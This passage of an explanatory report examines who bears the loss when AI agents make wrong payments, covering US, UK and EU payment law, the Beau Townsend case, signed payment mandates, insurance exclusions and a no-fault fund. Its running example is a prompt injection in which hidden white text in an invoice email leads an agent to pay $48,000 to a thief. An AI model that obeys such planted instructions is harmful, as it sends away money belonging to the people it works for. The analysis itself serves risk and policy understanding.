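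An indemnity changes who finally pays but does not affect the outsider's claim. In the table's last row, the vendor receives $6,000 from the supplier, and the company then repays the supplier. If the company is insolvent, the supplier bears the cost.

The EU directive goes further than the rule on outsiders, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability even to an injured person who accepted the terms. The family with the deleted photos could therefore claim despite a disclaimer. Manufacturers can still divide the cost among themselves. A firm that builds a small software company's tool into its agent may agree not to recover compensation from that company, and would then pay for the tool's defects itself.

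The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any promise to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the bill. It would still let a developer promise to reimburse a deployer. A large customer could negotiate for that promise, but a small business that accepts standard terms online usually can't.

A deployer may have more success negotiating with the firms its agent deals with. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases weekly and has a contractual right to cancel them within a week. If the seller had agreed to such a right beforehand, the company whose agent ordered 400 chairs instead of 40 could have cancelled the order.

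## Payment-fraud rules and insurance

When the invoice company discovers that its $48,000 is gone, it will probably contact its bank and its insurer before it sues anyone. Both can sometimes compensate a fraud victim without proof that anybody was negligent. Their decisions often depend on who authorised the payment or whom the thief deceived, which is hard to determine when an AI agent made the payment.

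### US consumers and Regulation E

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978 to protect people using new forms of payment. Regulation E, which implements the Act, requires banks to refund most of the money a consumer loses through unauthorised transfers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), consumers who give their bank proper notice typically lose no more than $500 on a debit card or $50 on a credit card, which a separate law covers.

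BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the regulation, under which a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Access devices include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation.

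The exclusion makes sense for someone who lends a card to a friend, because the cardholder can judge the friend better than the bank can. It is harsher on someone who gives an agent a bank login, because a consumer can't easily judge whether a model will follow hidden instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that the law presumes such transfers are authorised, even if the agent does something the consumer never intended.

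Suppose a consumer's agent receives a plumber's bill for $900, and hidden text makes it pay a thief. Who bears the loss depends on who initiated the transfer.

| Who initiated it | Result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The consumer, using the agent as a tool | No refund, because the consumer made the transfer |
| The agent or its supplier, using the login the consumer provided | No refund, because of the exclusion |
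| The thief, acting through the agent | The bank must refund the consumer |

The third view is the consumer's best argument. The CFPB's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device through fraud. However, this thief never had the login and only influenced the agent that had it. Banks can also point out that consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves generally get no refund under Regulation E. The consumer could not rely on the third view if the agent had invented the account number, because there would be no thief.

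Credit cards offer more protection. Regulation Z, the credit card rule, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a copy of Goodwin's text, notes that the consumer can still dispute a purchase they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that the card networks voluntarily go further than the law and waive all of the consumer's liability, though only for unauthorised payments.

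US regulators have done little to settle who bears the loss when an AI agent's payment goes wrong. In August 2025, the CFPB asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative" in obtaining financial data. The Center for Data Innovation argues in *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that the CFPB should update Regulation E so that consumers can dispute an agent's mistakes, such as buying the wrong quantity. Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

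Banks have begun to address the risk of AI agent losses in their customer terms, as JPMorgan Chase did in October. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### US businesses and Article 4A

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small differences, governs most of their bank transfers. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) and Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. It works in three steps:

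1. If the customer authorised the payment order, or agency law binds the customer to it, the customer bears the loss.
2. If not, the order still counts as the customer's if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure, and any restrictions the customer had set, in good faith.
3. Even then, the bank must give up the money if the customer proves that the order didn't come, directly or indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who had got into its systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled.

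A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering factors such as the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one can't later complain that the weaker one was inadequate.

The invoice company would probably lose at the first step in both versions, because it gave the agent permission to pay bills from its account. Even if the company persuaded a court that this permission covered only the vendor's real account, the agent would have used the company's own credentials, so the order would pass a procedure that checks only who sent it. At the third step, the company would have to show that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, but its own employee had told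 the agent to pay.

The company can improve its position beforehand by restricting which orders the bank may accept, for example by telling it to reject payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list. If the bank agreed and then paid the thief anyway, it couldn't claim to have followed the company's instructions or to have thought the agent had authority. The company would then have a good case for a refund. According to materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law, the bank owes a refund if an order was neither authorised nor effective under the security procedure.

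If a payment order names the vendor but gives someone else's account number, section 4A-207 generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number don't match. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a forged email led a company to send about $559,000 to a thief's account at a credit union. The credit union's software generated warnings about mismatched names, but nobody read them. A federal appeals court held that the credit union wasn't liable because it had no actual knowledge of the mismatch. A bank can therefore avoid liability when only its software detected the mismatch, even though the invoice company remains responsible for what its own software did.

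In version B, the company also has a claim against the stranger who received the $48,000. The law of restitution generally requires people to return money they received by mistake, even if they did nothing wrong. The stranger may have a defence if they spent the money in good faith before learning of the error.

### The UK and the EU

Under British law, banks must normally refund customers promptly for unauthorised payments. Since October 2024, they have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster deceives the customer into making a payment. The reimbursement rules cover consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and the sending bank can deduct up to £100. Victims who were grossly negligent may get nothing, unless they were vulnerable.

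*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British research institute RUSI, argued on 2 December 2026 that a payment made by an agent could fall outside both routes. Its hypothetical example is an attack like the one in version A on a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. The bank can say the payment was authorised, because the owner consented in advance to the agent settling invoices. But the APP rules describe a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer, and the owner never saw the hidden text.

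The owner has a reasonable reply on each route. On the first, permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts doesn't obviously include permission to pay whoever an email names. On the second, a fraudster who deceives the owner's software has arguably deceived the owner through it. The second argument fits the purpose of the scheme better, since the thief's conduct and the victim's loss are the same as in an ordinary invoice scam. It would be odd if the victim got nothing under either route because the software had authority to make the payment but wasn't a person who could be deceived.

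The invoice company receives 12,000 invoices a year, so it is probably too large for the APP scheme to cover. The scheme also wouldn't cover a small business in version B, because nobody deceived anyone. When a payment order gives the wrong account number, a British bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to refund it.

The EU's current second Payment Services Directive also requires refunds of unauthorised payments but gives no general right to a refund for payments people were tricked into making. A replacement that EU lawmakers agreed on in November 2025 will add a refund for consumers deceived by someone impersonating their bank. It didn't yet apply in December 2026, and the thief in version A impersonates a vendor, not a bank.

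The EU has a more useful rule for stopping the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a transfer in euros. A bank that fails to do this may have to refund the customer if the money goes to the wrong account. The check could catch the wrong account in both versions of the invoice case, but only if the agent's software stops when the bank reports a mismatch. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which an invoice agent might well do. UK banks offer a similar check.

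British regulators have started to address AI agents directly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the FCA published guidance for firms developing financial agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale, and that firms must work out which of these activities need its authorisation. Chargeflow also lists a Treasury consultation on payments by agents.

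### Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford

If neither bank has to refund the payment, the buyer and seller may have to divide the loss. The best-known US appeals decision on this is the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018).

Beau Townsend, a car dealership in Ohio, agreed to sell twenty Ford Explorers to Don Hinds, a dealership in Indiana, for about $736,225. A thief had already broken into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager, Jeff Columbro. The thief set up rules that sent Don Hinds's messages to Columbro's deleted items and copied them to a Gmail account, so that the thief could forward only the harmless ones to Columbro.

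Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque. The thief, writing from Columbro's real email address, asked for a wire transfer instead, citing "tax related procedures", and gave details of a Texas bank account belonging to K.B. Key Logistics. Don Hinds paid in three instalments and collected the cars. Columbro discovered the fraud when he called to ask about the cheque.

The trial court ordered Don Hinds to pay again because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back for a trial. It held that the loss should fall on the party in the best position to prevent the fraud, and that a trial court had to determine how responsible each dealership was.

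There was evidence against both dealers. Don Hinds had sent a large sum to an out-of-state account in another company's name without calling to confirm it. Beau Townsend had let a thief control an employee's email for about two months. Beau Townsend was also slow to inspect the email account after another dealer reported suspicious payment instructions, but Don Hinds had already paid by then, so the delay can't have caused the transfer.

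The court relied on two earlier cases:

- In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality* (2015), thieves had hacked both sides' email. The buyer lost $570,000 and had to bear all of it, because it had received two conflicting sets of payment instructions and hadn't called the seller.
- In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a lawyer knew that somebody had tried to divert his client's $63,000 settlement and didn't warn the other side. Two days later, the other side's lawyers sent the money to a thief. They didn't have to pay again.

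The Sixth Circuit drew on several areas of law, including the rules on forged cheques and mistakes in contracts. It also considered a 1945 Ohio case in which a car park's owner left it unstaffed and a teenager posing as the attendant crashed a customer's car. The owner could be liable to the customer because its carelessness had let the teenager appear to work there. By analogy, a business that carelessly lets a thief use its email account could be responsible for what the thief writes. The court acknowledged that Ohio courts hadn't applied this principle consistently, and its opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

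#### Applying the decision to version A

The company's argument against the vendor depends on how the thief sent the email. If the thief used an unrelated address, the vendor did nothing careless and the company still owes it the full $48,000. If the thief used the vendor's hacked mailbox, a court following *Beau Townsend* would compare the vendor's email security with the company's payment checks. If the court assigned 30% of the responsibility to the vendor and 70% to the company, the vendor would bear $14,400 and the company would have to pay it $33,600, on top of the money that went to the thief.

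Using an agent probably makes the company's position worse. Don Hinds's staff read a plausible message that the thief had written for people. In version A, a clerk reading the email would not have seen the thief's hidden text, and the fraud succeeded because the company let software read and act on it. The company would also have difficulty arguing that it reasonably relied on the hidden instruction, since genuine vendors don't send new bank details in invisible white text.

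But a machine's mistake isn't necessarily worse than a person's. If the same bank details had appeared openly, the agent would have been in much the same position as Don Hinds. The court should then compare the precautions each party could have taken. A person might notice an odd tone or a strange excuse, as the other dealer's staff apparently noticed something wrong. Software is better suited to checking every account number against the vendor record, so a company that uses an agent has less excuse for skipping that check.

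Logs could also make fault easier to prove. In *Beau Townsend*, the two sales managers disagreed about whether they had discussed payment by telephone. In the later case of *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC*, a fraudster diverted months of payments by asking a customer to change the postal address it had on file for its supplier. Each company blamed the other's email security, and the trial judge found that nobody had proved how the impostor got in. An agent's log could show what happened at the company using the agent, but not who had hacked the vendor's mailbox.

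In version B there is no fraud to prevent, and the vendor did not contribute to the error. The company must pay the vendor in full and try to recover its money from the stranger or the agent's supplier.

### Records of what the user authorised

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told it to buy, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. Payment companies are developing records that would show the customer's instructions.

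Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two digital records called mandates, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. An Intent Mandate contains the limits the user set, such as 40 chairs for no more than $5,000, and a Cart Mandate contains the specific purchase. Each carries a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone alters the record. If a prompt injection changed the order to 400 chairs after the user signed, the payment would no longer match the mandate.

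Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown program. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, so the bank can recognise the agent's purchases and apply the limits the cardholder has set.

These records could resolve some disputes quickly. If an agent bought 400 chairs under a mandate for 40, the buyer would have strong evidence that it hadn't authorised the purchase. The same record would help the seller if the buyer had signed for 400. But a signature doesn't prove that the information behind a purchase was true. RUSI describes how fraudsters copied the website of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley after the real one closed, and how ChatGPT included some of the copies in its shopping answers. An agent with a signed mandate to buy a pair of the brand's shoes for under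 £150 could stay within every limit and still pay a fake shop.

A mandate doesn't solve the Regulation E problem either. It may show that the agent lacked actual authority, but the exclusion for people who hand over an access device applies even when the recipient exceeds the instructions they were given. To recover the loss, the user would need a more generous network rule or a change in the law.

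The networks' default rules currently put much of the fraud risk on shops. *Know Your Agent* (Shaping Tomorrow, June 2026) reported that agents' purchases counted as ordinary online card payments and that liability did not shift away from the shop. In an ordinary online purchase, the shop usually loses the money if the cardholder successfully disputes the payment as fraud, but the card's issuer may bear the loss if it verified the cardholder at checkout. If the networks accept a signed mandate as equivalent verification, more of the loss could move to issuers. FBT Gibbons expects such private choices to determine how the industry handles disputes long before courts or legislatures do.

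Cryptocurrency payments have no comparable dispute system. Nobody can ordinarily reverse a completed transfer on a public blockchain, so the return of most of the money in the Grok theft depended on the thief. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose new payment systems with weaker protection than cards. A user who asks an agent to find the cheapest way to pay might unknowingly give up the right to a refund.

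### The AI exclusions in general liability insurance

US businesses commonly buy general liability insurance against claims by outsiders for injury or property damage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

| Form | Policy it modifies | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
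| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The first form therefore removes the most cover.

CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. CG 35 08, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for products, uses the same definition. Code counts as content, so the definition covers a language model that writes tool calls. Neither form distinguishes a prompt injection from a hallucination. If an agent turned off a customer's heating and the pipes burst, an insurer could rely on CG 40 47 whatever caused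 the error.

The exclusions don't affect the company's claim for its own $48,000, because general liability insurance wouldn't have covered that loss anyway. They matter more to a business whose agent damages someone's property or publishes a false accusation.

It isn't clear how many policies contain generative AI exclusions. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms give insurers the option of excluding the risk. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen more insurers file to use the forms, but an executive at ISO's parent company didn't know how many had adopted them. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

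The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) reports that the exclusion bars claims attributable to any actual or alleged use of AI. Such an exclusion would especially hurt a firm that sells invoice agents, because the firm would normally rely on professional liability insurance if a customer sued over a wrong payment.

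### When a crime policy covers a deceived machine

Crime insurance is the most obvious cover for version A because it pays for money stolen from the insured business. Insurers have long argued that it shouldn't cover money that an employee sends voluntarily, even if a thief tricked the employee into sending it.

Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument in July 2018. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance*, employees wired money after receiving emails that seemed to come from a senior colleague. The court held that their actions didn't break the causal link between the forged emails and the loss (Covington, *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage*, 2018).

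A week later, the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling v Travelers* (2018), which closely resembled version A. A manufacturer received emails from someone posing as a Chinese vendor, who asked for payment to a new account because of an audit. It sent $834,000, according to *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme*. The insurer had to pay. Traub Lieberman, a law firm, summarises the reasoning as a two-step chain in which the fraudulent emails led to the company's internal actions and the transfer. The court found this direct enough to count as a loss caused by computer fraud.

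By that reasoning, version A should qualify too. The thief used a computer to cause a transfer, and the agent's processing of the email seems to break that causal link no more than an employee's decision does. Other courts have been stricter. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court ruled that a similar vendor fraud wasn't covered because the thief's email was merely incidental to payments the company had approved.

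Lande (2018), in *Cyberinsurance Covers Claim, But Probably Not for Long*, predicted that insurers would respond to the 2018 rulings by rewriting their terms. Many crime policies now put these frauds under separate "social engineering" cover, often with a low limit and a requirement to confirm changed bank details by telephone. If this covers only an employee who relied on a false instruction, the insurer can object that software isn't an employee. If the policy's computer fraud cover requires unauthorized access to the system, the insurer can object that the thief only sent an email. A company with both kinds of cover could therefore be unable to claim under either.

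### Cyber policies and the new AI cover

Most cyber policies cover losses from a security event, such as a break-in or stolen data. Agents can cause losses without one, because they often use access that the business gave them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording. Most are clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, says losses remain covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

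If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. That would exclude many hallucinations. A prompt injection is more likely to qualify because it involves an attacker, but the policy's definition of a security event must still include planted text.

Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for AI-specific risks, such as poor model performance, hallucinations and intellectual property infringement. The likely result for the invoice company depends on its type of policy.

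| Cover | Version A: planted bank details | Version B: invented account number |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Doesn't cover the company's own lost money | The same |
| Crime | Possible, depending on who or what the policy says the thief must deceive | Unlikely, because nobody committed fraud |
| Cyber | Possible if planted text counts as a security event | Unlikely |
| Specialist AI cover | Possible, depending on how the policy treats attacks | The best chance, if the policy covers hallucinations and the resulting loss |

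Insurers find these risks hard to price because they have little claims history. They also worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $48,000. Its expected cost is $480,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $1 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $48 million and otherwise pays nothing. Insurers therefore have a reason to limit cover even when the average loss is small.

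Human supervision also affects the price of insurance. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026), the insurance broker Lockton warns that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. An insurer that relied on employees to approve payments would need to reconsider its estimate of the risk if those employees approved almost everything the agent proposed.

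### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme would pay victims of agents' errors regardless of who was careless. The UK's APP scheme comes fairly close, since a victim doesn't have to prove that either bank was at fault. A fund for agents, paid for by a levy on developers and suppliers, could go further and cover errors that involve no fraudster.

The fund's main advantage is that it would cover residual loss, which negligence law leaves with the victim. It could also pay small claims that would cost more to litigate than they are worth, and it wouldn't always need to establish whether an attacker or the model had caused the error. Strict liability shares some of these advantages, but the victim must still find a defendant who can pay.

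The usual objection to refunding losses is that people take less care when somebody else pays. If a fund refunded everything, the company could save $1,800 a year by no longer calling vendors about changed bank details. Making the supplier pay for everything would have the same drawback.

The fund could prevent this by leaving part of each loss with the company. With the earlier made-up figures, the calls prevent $25,920 in losses a year. If the company bears a share *s*, they are still worth making when

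*s* × $25,920 > $1,800

or when *s* is above about 7%. A scheme that refunded 90% of each loss would therefore preserve the incentive. A flat deduction of $100 per claim, similar to the UK's, would not. The company expects only 0.6 successful frauds a year, so the deductions would cost it about $60 a year without the calls. That may be enough to discourage trivial claims, but it won't pay for telephone calls.

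Consumers need different terms, because losing 10% of their savings could be serious and they can do less to prevent an agent's error. The UK scheme instead relies mainly on the banks' incentives. Making the receiving bank pay half gives it a reason to look for accounts that thieves use. A fund for agents could charge suppliers according to their customers' losses, so suppliers with safer products would pay less.

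Refusing to pay victims who were grossly negligent would also encourage care, but it would bring back some of the arguments about fault that the fund was meant to avoid. The fund would have to guard against false claims as well. In version B, a dishonest company could arrange for a "stranger" to receive the $48,000, blame the agent's hallucination and share the refund with its accomplice. The fund would therefore need reliable logs, even if it paid claims regardless of fault.
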